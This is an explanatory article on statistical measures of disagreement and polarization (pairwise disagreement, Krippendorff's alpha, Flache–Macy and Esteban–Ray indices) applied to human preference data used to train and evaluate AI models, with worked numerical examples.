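# Measuring polarization and disagreement in preference data from annotators, stakeholders and users

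## Disagreement, polarization and the data they are measured on

Preference data are records of how people judge the behaviour of an AI system. Developers collect them from annotators (people paid to judge a system's output), from users and sometimes from other stakeholders, and use them to train and test models. People often answer the same question differently. The usual summaries, an average rating or a majority label, can be the same whether people are unsure, hold a wide range of views or have split into opposing camps. Statisticians, economists and political scientists have developed measures that distinguish these cases, mostly for work on incomes and public opinion.

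To see the difficulty, suppose 100 people rate whether a model should comply with a request, on a scale from 1 (certainly should not) to 5 (certainly should).

| | Say 1 | Say 2 | Say 3 | Say 4 | Say 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Case B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Case C | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.8 |

Cases A and B both have an average of 3, and a vote would end in a tie in both, since as many people lean towards complying as towards refusing. The average would also be 3 if all 100 people chose the middle point because they had no opinion. A compromise, such as a partial answer with a warning, might suit many people in case B, but nobody in case A chose the middle. Case C has a clear majority for refusal. Its average of 1.8 would be the same if 80 people said 2 and 20 said 1, although nobody in that group would favour complying.

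Converting the five points to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4) makes calculation easier, because two people can then differ by at most 1. The averages become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The conversion assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, but raters may not see these steps as equal.

Summaries of this kind are standard in AI development. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) observe that current practice often treats disagreement among annotators as statistical noise to average out. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the majority vote as the normal way to combine several people's labels. Sometimes dataset creators remove the disagreement before publication. The original public version of HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, left out the examples on which annotators disagreed strongly.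 Outsiders could examine those examples only after Zhang and colleagues released the individual answers with the creators' help.

### Ratings, comparisons, rankings and approvals

Ratings place one item on a scale. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues came much closer to the example above by having 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. One prompt that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Data of this form suit the study of polarization best, because ratings record how far apart opinions are as well as their direction, and 100 answers to one question are enough to draw a histogram. However, people may use the scale differently, so one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 4.

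A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two AI responses is better than the other. Training on such judgements is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the choice between relative orderings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data. Developers commonly train on the orderings, and many also ask people how much better the preferred response is. A five-point scale allows a tie, but some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces people to favour one response.

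Developers use comparisons to train a reward model, a model that predicts which response people prefer. It gives every response a score, and training adjusts the scores until the differences between them fit people's choices as well as possible. Developers then tune the language model to produce responses that score highly.

In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

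$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60 of 100 people choose A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It is the same whether 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 lean slightly towards A and would each pick it six times in ten. If the developer takes a majority vote first, a 60–40 split gets the same training label as a unanimous choice. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets and found that the predicted gap between two responses was about as large where annotators had disagreed as where they had agreed. This held even when they trained on every individual answer rather than the majority label.

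A choice between two options also cannot distinguish a wide spread of views from a split into camps, because it has no middle answer. In *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) addressed this problem in survey research, where many questions allow only yes or no, by adding related questions together into longer scales. For instance, they combined seven items on the conditions under which abortion should be legal into one scale.

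Rankings and approvals cover several responses at once. A ranking shows the order of the responses but not how strongly a person prefers one to the next, and a person who ranks three responses may dislike all of them. An approval marks each response separately as acceptable or not. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected approvals from 20 participants in Malaysia. Three participants judged each prompt, and each marked three candidate responses. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority approval, meaning that two or more of the three participants approved them, so picking a single winner discarded at least one other response with majority approval. The third candidate response was the winner on only 14 prompts but had majority approval on 73.

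Participants approved 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or about 65%. If each of them had approved every response independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority approval, close to the 79% observed. The 79% is therefore good evidence that picking a single winner leaves out much of what people find acceptable, but it is not evidence that the discarded responses had their own distinct supporters. For that claim, Chua and colleagues rely on the written reasons participants gave.

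### Disagreement, dispersion, polarization and unreliable answers

Two people disagree when their answers differ, and on a scale they disagree more the further apart their answers are. Pairwise disagreement measures this for a whole group as the average distance between the answers of two people drawn at random or, for a yes/no question, the chance that their answers differ. Dispersion is the more general idea of how spread out the answers are, whatever the shape of their distribution. Pairwise disagreement is one measure of dispersion, and variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is another.

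From here on, polarization means division into a few sizeable camps that agree internally and differ from each other. Polarized opinions are usually dispersed too, but a polarized group can have less dispersion than an unpolarized one. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two groups of six people. In one group, the opinions are evenly spaced at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. In the other, three people are at −0.5 and three are at 0.5. Dispersion, measured as the sum of squared distances from the mean, is 2.8 in the evenly spaced group and 1.5 in the divided one.

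Musco and colleagues define polarization so that it does not depend on the absolute distance between opinions. Multiplying everybody's opinion by the same number leaves it unchanged, and camps at 0.49 and 0.51 are as polarized as camps at 0 and 1. This definition suits the simulated networks they study, where opinions converge over time and the aim is to see what pattern remains. It is a poor fit for a question about whether a model should comply, because a gap of 0.02 would hardly concern anybody.

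Different measures of dispersion can also rank the same cases differently. Li and colleagues report both variance and entropy. Entropy reflects how evenly the answers are spread over the available points, regardless of how far apart those points are. Of the three example cases, A has the highest variance and B the highest entropy.

One reason to measure polarization in particular is that a small group of annotators may have noticed something the rest missed. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, mention coded language in hateful posts, which most annotators miss and members of the targeted minority recognize. Ratings of such a post would look like case C, with a minority far from everyone else, and a majority vote would label the post harmless.

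Answers can also be unreliable, because a person may have no view and press a button anyway, or may misread the item. If 100 people with no opinion each chose between 1 and 5 by tossing a coin, the result would look much like case A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should establish whether answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. A single round of answers to one question is not enough to establish this. The problem is worse with small panels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of social-media posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split might come from one person misreading.

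Still, carelessness does not explain most disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from what it calls preference ambiguity, where several responses are valid for users with different intentions. For example, one reader may want detail that another finds long-winded. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed comparisons and judged that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt contributed to the disagreement in more than 75% of them. This is their interpretation of why the annotators differed, but it fits the examples they print.

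### Four dimensions of polarization, and some others

Social scientists use the word polarization more broadly. DiMaggio and colleagues separated four dimensions of polarization, each with its own measure, to find out whether Americans had become more divided since the 1970s.

One dimension is dispersion, measured by variance, which they counted as polarization because a centrist consensus becomes harder to maintain as opinions spread out. The other is bimodality, the gathering of opinion around two separate positions with few people in between. They measured it with kurtosis, a statistic that is positive when answers bunch around one point, 0 for the normal bell curve, and close to −2 when answers form two equal peaks. Their own results show that the two dimensions can change differently. On a combined scale of social attitudes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American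 households, the variance among voters fell over two decades, so their views covered a narrower range, but the distribution became slightly flatter as people moved a little away from the centre of that range.

Their third dimension, constraint, is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. They included it because opinion can be polarized on every issue without dividing people into lasting political camps. If everybody took an extreme position on every issue but chose which extreme by flipping a coin, each issue would be as polarized as possible, yet people who agreed on one issue would often disagree on the next. DiMaggio and colleagues expected such a world to produce gridlock rather than civil strife.

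Consolidation is the alignment of opinions with social groups, such as age bands, religions or parties, that are fixed before anybody looks at the answers. DiMaggio and colleagues argued that two groups are polarized in a way likely to cause conflict only if their average opinions are far apart and each group is fairly united, because nobody can speak for a divided group.

A histogram of answers to one question shows neither constraint nor consolidation. Suppose that half the people in case A are under 40. The 50 who say 5 could be exactly those under 40, or each age group could be split evenly, 25 to 25. The histogram would be the same, but a developer could use age to predict who wants what only in the first situation.

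The four dimensions seldom changed together. Of the opinions that DiMaggio and colleagues tracked, only those on abortion in the General Social Survey increased in dispersion, bimodality and constraint. Americans' opinions on women's roles and crime became more similar.

Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016), in *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, divide polarization more finely, into nine senses. They define spread as the distance between the two most extreme answers, which is the same in cases A, B and C. Coverage is the share of positions that at least one person holds, and is highest in case B. Other senses require groups, which can be either given or found from the answers themselves (Bramson and colleagues cut the histogram at its low points). With groups, one can measure how far apart their averages are, how much they overlap and how united each one is.

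Definitions of polarization conflict on how the number of groups matters. Bramson and colleagues hold that, other things being equal, more groups mean more polarization. They acknowledge that some earlier definitions treat a large number of groups as a sign that polarization is absent, and the definition above, with its few sizeable camps, is consistent with those. A population split into 20 small factions is fragmented, but it has no two large opposing blocs. Affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust between groups, is a separate concept. Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, estimates it separately from ideological polarization. Ratings of a model's behaviour do not record it.

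Case A is arguably the most polarized of the three, since its two equal camps are as far apart as the scale allows. Ranking the other two is harder. In case C the camps are just as far apart and just as united as in case A, but one is four times the size of the other. Case B has no camps in the ordinary sense, though one could also describe it as five groups of 20 whose members agree completely, with each group close to its neighbours on the scale. Whether B or C ranks higher depends on how much weight a measure gives to distance, the number of groups and their size.

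## How often two people disagree

Pairwise disagreement is the average distance between the answers of two people drawn at random. It depends only on the answers and a rule for measuring the distance between two answers, so it can be computed without sorting people into groups.

On a yes/no question the distance is 0 if two people agree and 1 if they differ. Let *p* be the share of people who say yes. The chance of drawing a yes and then a no is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of drawing a no and then a yes is the same. The chance that two people differ is therefore

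$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

The probability that two randomly drawn people disagree is 0 when everybody agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the group is evenly split, since half of all draws then pair people from the same side. As the split becomes less even, the probability falls slowly at first, to 0.48 at 60–40, then to 0.42 at 70–30 and 0.18 at 90–10.

The formula assumes drawing with replacement, so the same person can be drawn twice, which always counts as agreement. In a group of *n* people, this happens in one of every *n* pairs drawn, on average. Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) removes these pairs and gives the chance that two different people disagree. For 100 people who are evenly split, the correction only raises the figure from 0.500 to 0.505. For three annotators who split 2–1, it raises the figure from 0.44 to 0.67, since two of the three possible pairs disagree.

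Small panels need the correction because the uncorrected figure is too low on average. Suppose a large population is evenly split on a question and a developer puts the question to many panels of three. About a quarter of the panels will be unanimous and three quarters will split 2–1. The uncorrected figure averages 0.33 across the panels. The corrected figure averages 0.50, the true value for the population, although it can still be far off for any single panel.

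### Choosing a distance

With more than two possible answers, the calculation runs over every pair of answers. If a share $p_i$ of people give answer *i*, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between answers *i* and *j*, then

$$Q = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Statisticians call this Rao's quadratic entropy, after C. R. Rao. Ecologists use it to measure the diversity of species in a habitat, where $d_{ij}$ is the difference between species $i$ and $j$. *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (2013) points out that researchers can interpret the same measure, applied to the same kind of data, as either polarization or diversity. In the terms used here, *Q* measures dispersion.

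In the example from the previous section, on the scale from 0 to 1, case A has 50 people at each end, case B has 20 at each of the five points, and case C has 80 at 0 and 20 at 1. Drawing two people at random, with replacement, gives these distances:

| Distance between the two people | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Case B | 20% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% |
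| Case C | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

One can reasonably turn these distances into a single number by counting every difference as 1 regardless of its size, by averaging the distances as they are, or by squaring them before averaging.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every difference counts as 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Mean absolute distance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Mean squared distance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
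| Variance (half the row above) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.16 |

Variance belongs in this table because it is always half the mean squared distance between two people. To see why, write each answer as the mean plus a deviation. The squared difference between two people is then the square of one deviation, plus the square of the other, minus twice their product. Averaged over all pairs, the products cancel, because deviations from the mean add up to zero. Each of the two squares averages to the variance, so the total is twice the variance. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, which describes a software package for measuring agreement, states the identity for sums. Dividing both sides by the number of people, *n*, gives

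$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,\,j}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

The identity helps when reading papers that give these quantities other names. In *Towards Consensus*, Rácz and Rigobon (2022) call the squared difference between two people's opinions disagreement, and the sum of squared deviations from the mean polarization. By the identity, polarization in this sense equals the sum of disagreement over all pairs, divided by the number of people. This suits their aim of bringing a social network closer to consensus, but it measures dispersion and does not detect camps.

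Cases B and C swap order between the second and third rows of the table. Squaring shrinks most of the distances in case B, which lie between 0 and 1 (0.25 becomes 0.0625 and 0.5 becomes 0.25), but doesn't change those in case C, which are all 0 or 1. Two people at opposite ends of the scale count four times as much as two people at adjacent points under absolute distance, and 16 times as much under squared distance. Raising the distances to a power between 1 and 2 gives intermediate results, and the order of B and C flips at a power of about 1.4. Choosing a power means judging how much worse a large disagreement is than a small one.

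The five-point scale makes this harder because it is ordinal, meaning that its points have a clear order but the size of the steps between them is unclear. Suppose that raters see 1 and 2 as nearly the same answer, and likewise 4 and 5, so that the points really lie at 0, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The variance in case B then rises from 0.125 to 0.181, above the 0.16 of case C, even though nobody has changed their answer.

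Mean absolute distance is more robust here. A five-point scale can be cut in two at four places, and each cut turns the rating into a yes/no question, such as whether a person answered 3 or higher. In case C, 20% of people are above each cut, so the chance that two people fall on different sides is 0.32 at all four. In case B it is 0.32 at the outer two cuts and 0.48 at the inner two, and in case A it is 0.50 at all four. The distance between two people is the total width of the steps that separate them, so the mean absolute distance in each case is the average of its four probabilities, weighted by the width of each step. Whatever widths the raters have in mind, case B cannot fall below case C, and case A cannot fall below either.

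In other pairs, one case may be more divided at a low cut and the other at a high cut. Which case ranks as more divided then depends on the widths, so reporting the disagreement at each cut is more informative than choosing a set of widths and publishing a single number.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The measures so far describe one question at a time. Researchers who collect labels on many items usually want to know whether the labels are reliable, and often report Krippendorff's alpha. It works with any number of raters and tolerates missing answers, which suits datasets in which each annotator sees only some of the items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

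$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between two people's answers to the same item. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement, the average distance between two answers drawn without replacement from all the answers in the dataset, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 if people always agree. It is 0 if two answers to the same item differ as much, on average, as two answers picked from the whole dataset, and negative if they differ more.

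In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Of their 20 answers, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1. The chance that two answers drawn at random from the 20 differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.10, so agreement on 60% of items is only slightly better than chance.

Alpha also depends on the choice of distance. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers place 12 items in categories 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if every difference counts the same, 0.82 with his ordinal distance and 0.85 with squared numerical distance. His ordinal distance between two points is based on how many answers lie between them, so the size of each step depends on how people used the scale. If one pooled the 300 answers from cases A, B and C, the step from 1 to 2 would be 4.25 times as wide as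 the step from 2 to 3, only because so many people chose 1. The package that Hughes describes instead spaces adjacent ranks equally, so two researchers who both report an ordinal alpha may have used different distances.

Absolute distance is a poor choice for calculating alpha, although it has advantages for comparing single questions. Hughes warns that using it in alpha is "disastrous" because it makes the estimate substantially too low.

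A single item can also have a large effect on alpha. In the same 12-item example, the four observers gave four different answers to one item and nearly always agreed on the rest. Hughes found that leaving that item out raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. A low alpha may therefore come from a few very divisive items or from moderate disagreement everywhere. To tell which, one has to look at the disagreement on each item.

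### When one label is rare

Suppose two raters check 100 responses from a model. Both call 90 safe, and on the other 10 one rater says safe and the other says unsafe. They agree on 90% of the responses, but alpha is slightly below zero. Of their 200 answers, 190 are "safe" and 10 are "unsafe", so the expected disagreement is 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199), or about 0.0955. The observed disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.0955, or about −0.05.

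The argument for this result is that the raters have shown no shared ability to recognize an unsafe response. Each time one of them called a response unsafe, the other called it safe. If the ten "unsafe" labels had been scattered at random over the 200, the raters would still have agreed on about 90% of the responses. A developer who wanted to train a filter for unsafe responses on these labels could not tell from the agreement rate that they are unreliable, but could tell from alpha.

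Critics object that the 90 responses may have been plainly safe, in which case the raters agreed by judging correctly rather than by chance. Alpha cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its value depends heavily on which items are in the dataset. If the developer adds 50 plainly unsafe responses and both raters rate them all unsafe, alpha rises to 0.86, although the raters have not changed their judgements on the original 100.

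Both arguments are right, but about different questions. Alpha measures how well raters tell apart the items in a particular dataset, so the defence holds for anyone who needs the labels to do that. For how much people disagree about a model's behaviour in general, alpha is a poor measure and the raw disagreement rate of 10% is better. When a label is rare, it also helps to report how often the raters agreed on the responses that at least one of them called unsafe. Here they agreed on none of the ten. Alpha is also unstable when a label is rare. It would have been 0.14 if the raters had agreed that just one of the ten was unsafe.

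### Random answers and consistent camps

Krippendorff describes an alpha of 0 as the absence of reliability, which occurs when observers cannot distinguish the items or answer at random. When people judge how a model should behave, there is another possible cause. Suppose that 100 people say whether a model should comply with each of ten requests, and compare two situations:

- Everybody tosses a coin for every request.
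- There are two camps of 50. One camp wants the model to comply with requests 1 to 5 and refuse the rest, and the other wants the exact opposite.

Whether people answer by coin toss or belong to two opposing camps, each request splits the group about evenly, and about half of all the answers are "comply". The observed and expected disagreement are therefore both about 0.5, and alpha is about 0. Yet the members of each camp agree on which requests to comply with, so alpha within either camp alone would be 1. A developer might reasonably discard the coin tosses, but discarding the camps' answers would lose two clear and opposite sets of wishes.

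Comparing pairs of people distinguishes the two situations. Two people in the same camp agree on all ten requests and two from different camps agree on none, while two coin-tossers usually agree on about five. The average distance between two people is the same in both situations, but the distances vary much more when there are two camps.

Flache and Macy (2011), in *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, built a measure on this idea. They wanted to know when simulated people who influence one another split into opposing camps. For each pair of people they average the absolute distance between their answers over all the questions, and they define polarization as the variance of these distances over all pairs. Their answers run from −1 to 1. Flache (2017), in *About renegades and outgroup-haters*, adapts the measure to a single question with answers from 0 to 1:

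$$P = \frac{4}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(|x_i-x_j|-\bar{d}\right)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of people and $\bar{d}$ is the mean absolute distance. The factor of 4 sets the maximum at 1, which occurs when half the population is at each end of the scale. Flache includes each person's distance of 0 from themselves, which the original measure leaves out, but this makes hardly any difference with 100 people.

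The table already has the numbers needed to calculate *P*. The variance of the distances is the mean squared distance minus the square of the mean absolute distance. For case A this is 0.50 − 0.50², or 0.25, so *P* is 1. For case B it is 0.25 − 0.40², or 0.09, so *P* is 0.36. *P* is 0.87 for case C, so both A and C score far higher than B.

The score of 0.36 for case B is partly due to the five-point scale, which puts 40% of the people at the two ends. Flache and Macy report about 0.21 for opinions spread evenly over a continuous range. Scores from scales with different numbers of points are therefore not comparable.

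*P* can distinguish coin-tossers from camps only when there are several questions. On a single yes/no question, both groups split evenly and score 1, so *P* does no better than alpha. Turner and Smaldino (2018), in *Paths to Polarization*, assigned 100 simulated people a random extreme answer on each of *K* questions, for every *K* from 1 to 12, and found that the score was about 1/*K*. They also proved that it is exactly 1/*K* in a very large population. The score falls because the distance between two people is an average over the questions, and averaging *K* independent coin tosses divides their variance by *K*. Two camps that oppose each other on everything keep the maximum variance however many questions there are. With ten requests, the coin-tossers score about 0.1 and the camps score 1.

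This property also affects comparisons between datasets. Flache and Macy found that polarization in their simulations fell as the number of issues (*K*) rose. Turner and Smaldino repeated the simulations and found that the fall closely followed 1/*K*, so it may come more from the measure than from how people influence one another. They do not conclude that the measure is wrong, because a community with many combinations of extreme views can reasonably count as less polarized than one with only two. But a set of 20 questions will tend to produce a lower score than a set of five, and that difference is not evidence of greater agreement.

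Questions that everyone agrees on also lower the score. If two camps oppose each other on three requests out of ten and agree on the other seven, the distance between them is 0.3 and *P* is 0.09, slightly less than the coin-tossers' 0.1. On the three disputed requests alone, the camps would score 1 and the coin-tossers about 0.33. The measure is therefore worth calculating on the disputed questions alone as well as on the whole set.

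A low score also does not prove that people answered carelessly. People with firm views on every request would score the same as people who answered by tossing a coin if their view on one request did not help predict their view on the next. DiMaggio and colleagues call this kind of predictability "constraint". Telling firm views from careless answers requires other evidence, such as the same people's answers when asked again.

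The measure can also score an evenly spread group higher than one divided into camps. Musco and colleagues compared two such groups of six people. On Flache and Macy's original scale, with each person's distance from themselves included, the evenly spread group scores 0.33. The divided group scores 0.25 because its camps are only half the scale apart.

Group size affects *P* indirectly. On a yes/no question, *P* is 1 for a 50–50 split, 0.87 for 80–20, 0.59 for 90–10 and 0.34 for 95–5. A 95–5 split scores almost as high as the even spread in case B. The formula fixes how quickly the score falls as one camp shrinks. Unlike the Esteban–Ray index, it has no parameter for giving a small camp more or less weight.

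## Adding group size: the Esteban–Ray index

Pairwise disagreement gives the same weight to a person who shares their view with half the population as to a person who holds it alone. In *On the Measurement of Polarization* (1994), the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index that also accounts for how many people share each view. They developed it for incomes, but researchers have since applied it to many other characteristics.

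The example from Musco and colleagues showed that a divided group can be less dispersed than an evenly spread one. Esteban and Mayoral describe the same effect with incomes in *Social divisions and Conflict*. If money moves from richer to poorer people only within each half of the population, inequality falls, but the society splits into a rich group and a poor group.

The index starts from the antagonism that one person feels towards another, which is the product of identification and alienation. Identification depends on the share of the population that gives the same answer as this person, and alienation is the distance between the two people's answers. Polarization is the sum of antagonism over all pairs:

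$$P = \sum_i \sum_j p_i^{1+\gamma}\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

As before, $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer *i* and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between answers *i* and *j*. The identification exponent, γ (called α in most papers), sets how strongly group size counts. A person who gives answer *i* feels antagonism of $p_i^{\gamma} d_{ij}$ towards each person who gives answer *j*. Counting everyone on both sides multiplies this by $p_i$ and $p_j$, which is why the exponent on $p_i$ in the formula is 1 + γ. If γ is 0, group size has no effect on antagonism and the index is the mean absolute distance.

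Many empirical papers use an exponent of 1. In case A, where 50 people are at each end of the scale, each camp then contributes 0.5² × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125, and the index is 0.25. In case C, the 80 people at one end contribute 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 and the 20 at the other end contribute 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.032, so the index is 0.16. In case B, 20% of people give each answer, so the index is 0.2 times the mean absolute distance of 0.40, or 0.08.

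| Identification exponent | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean absolute distance) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 0.25 | 0.420 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.179 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 1.6 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.124 |

Scores can only be compared within a row, because raising shares below 1 to a higher power makes every score smaller. Case A always ranks first. Cases B and C swap places at an exponent of about 0.29. Above that, case B's even spread counts as less polarized than case C's lopsided split, because all of B's groups are small.

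### The axioms and the permitted exponents

Esteban and Ray derived the formula from conditions that they thought any measure of polarization should satisfy. The most basic one, Condition H, requires that if one society is more polarized than another, it remains so when both populations grow by the same factor. The index can therefore use either head counts or shares, but comparing panels of different sizes requires shares. With head counts and an exponent of 1, a panel of 200 would score eight times as high as a panel of 100 with the same mix of opinions.

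The other conditions are three axioms about societies with three groups. In the pictures below, each number is a group's size, and its position shows where the group is on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the index at an exponent of 1.

```
                    0                                       1    Index
Axiom 1   before    60                                  20  20   0.184
          after     60                                    40     0.228

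Axiom 2   before    50                      20              30   0.174
          after     50                              20      30   0.182

Axiom 3   before    30                  40                  30   0.138
          after     40                  20                  40   0.176
```

- **Axiom 1 (merging).** If two small groups are close together and far from a large one, merging them at their midpoint raises polarization.
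- **Axiom 2 (moving away from the larger side).** Take two groups of unequal size at the ends and a group in between that is nearer to the smaller one. Polarization rises if the group in between moves further towards the smaller one.
- **Axiom 3 (a shrinking middle).** Take two equal groups at the ends and another group halfway between them. Polarization rises if people leave the middle in equal numbers for the two ends.

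Pairwise disagreement satisfies Axioms 2 and 3 but not Axiom 1. In the picture for Axiom 1, the mean absolute distance falls from 0.464 to 0.456 because the 40 people on the right no longer disagree with one another. An index that accounts for group size can rise instead, because those 40 people now form one group.

Esteban and Ray concluded that only indices of the form above, with an exponent greater than 0 and at most about 1.6, satisfy all these conditions. Kawada, Nakamura and Sunada (2018), in *A characterization of the Esteban–Ray polarization measures*, found a counterexample to this theorem and corrected the theorem by strengthening Axiom 1.

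The upper limit comes from Axiom 3. When people leave a large middle group, those who stay identify less with their group, and with a high exponent this loss can outweigh the growth of the two ends. Suppose 20 people are at each end and 60 are in the middle, then 5 move from the middle to each end. At an exponent of 1, the index rises from 0.112 to 0.125. At 1.6 it barely rises, from 0.0682 to 0.0684, and at 2 it falls from 0.051 to 0.047.

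### Two camps and small minorities

Many questions about AI output have only two answers. If a share *p* of people say yes, the distance between yes and no is 1 and the exponent is 1, the index becomes

$$P = p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2p = p(1-p)$$

This is exactly half of pairwise disagreement, so it ranks yes/no questions in the same order. The index also gives this order with any other permitted exponent.

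With two camps, the exponent affects the ranking only if the distance between the camps varies. For example, at an exponent of 1, a 50–50 split at a distance of 0.7 scores 0.175, higher than the 0.160 for an 80–20 split at a distance of 1. At an exponent of 1.6, the order reverses, with 0.115 for the 50–50 split and 0.124 for the 80–20 split. With three or more groups, identification can change the order even at an exponent of 1, as it does for cases B and C.

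The formula also shows how much each side contributes to the index. In a 90–10 split, the index at an exponent of 1 is 0.09. The majority's antagonism towards the minority contributes 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081, and the minority's antagonism towards the majority contributes 0.009.

At an exponent of 1, the index counts each member of the minority as much as each member of the majority. Someone in the minority disagrees with nine times as many people but shares their view with only a ninth as many, and the two effects cancel out. The majority contributes 90% of the total because it contains 90% of the people. At an exponent of 1.6 it contributes 97%, so each of its members counts for more than a member of the minority. Under pairwise disagreement, which ignores identification, each side contributes half.

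Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. In *Polarization*, Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004) say they are interested in organized, large-scale unrest, such as strikes and rebellions, which requires groups of some size. They add that isolated individuals can matter too, but do not study them. A developer checking whether a model's output is harmful may care most about a small group. If 10% of annotators recognize coded language that the rest miss, the index is only 0.09, just over a third of its value for an even split.

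A low score therefore means that there is no large opposing camp, but the minority's objection may still be strong and correct. Reporting the minority's size and its distance from everyone else alongside the index avoids this confusion. Lowering the exponent would not help with a yes/no question, because the scores stay in the same order. Giving the minority a larger group weight might help, but that is a separate choice, covered under "Disagreement within and between groups, and how groups are weighted".

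### Answers without distances

Some questions offer several answers that have no natural order. People might choose which of five responses they like best, or give different reasons for rejecting the same one. The economist Marta Reynal-Querol proposed an index for ethnic and religious groups, where distances are similarly hard to define:

$$RQ = 4\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)$$

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, show that this is the Esteban–Ray index with a distance of 1 between any two groups, an exponent of 1 and a multiplier of 4, which sets the maximum at 1. Reynal-Querol and Montalvo (2004), in *Discrete polarization and the measurement of potential ethnic conflict*, found that without distances, only an exponent of 1 preserves the basic properties of polarization. Huremović and Ozkes (2020), in *Polarization in networks*, extended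 the axioms to networks and similarly found that only one version of the index is justified there.

Economists usually compare this index with fractionalization, their name for pairwise disagreement when every difference counts as 1. For two groups, the Reynal-Querol index is always twice the fractionalization, but with more groups the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose 60 people prefer one response and 40 prefer another. Fractionalization is 0.48 and the Reynal-Querol index is 0.96. If the 40 now divide evenly among four different responses, fractionalization rises to 0.60 because they also disagree with each other, but the Reynal-Querol index falls to 0.72 because there is no longer a second large group.

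The index should not replace the Esteban–Ray index when there are distances between answers. Cases B and C both score 0.64 because the formula treats the five points of the scale as unrelated answers, so the score does not reflect that many people in case B gave answers close to one another.

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that ethnic polarization helped to explain the incidence of civil wars. They argued that many earlier studies had found no link between ethnic diversity and civil war because those studies measured fractionalization instead of polarization. This is evidence that group size matters for armed conflict between ethnic groups, but it does not show that the same formula suits opinions about AI.

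Esteban and Mayoral argue that the choice of index should follow from the mechanism the researcher has in mind. In the theory they describe, fractionalization matters when groups fight over private gains, such as oil revenue, and polarization matters when they fight over public ones, such as political power or the dominance of a religion. A model's default behaviour is arguably closer to a public good, because one default applies to every user and people who want opposite defaults cannot both get them. If each user can choose a setting, much of that conflict disappears, and the variety of views may matter more than the size of the camps. But the comparison is loose, because the theory is about groups that spend resources on fighting, and raters do not.

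### How antagonism grows with distance

In the Esteban–Ray index, doubling the distance between two people doubles their alienation. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, showed that this follows from a technical assumption rather than from the idea of polarization. Esteban and Ray assumed that people are infinitely divisible, so a group could be any fraction of a person. Without this assumption, many other indices satisfy the same conditions.

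They also worked out what each condition requires:

- **Condition H** requires antagonism to be the product of a power of group size and some function of distance.
- **Axiom 1** requires the identification exponent to be above 0.
- **Axiom 2** requires alienation to be convex, which means that each further step in distance adds at least as much alienation as the step before.
- **Axiom 3** limits which exponents can go with which alienation functions.

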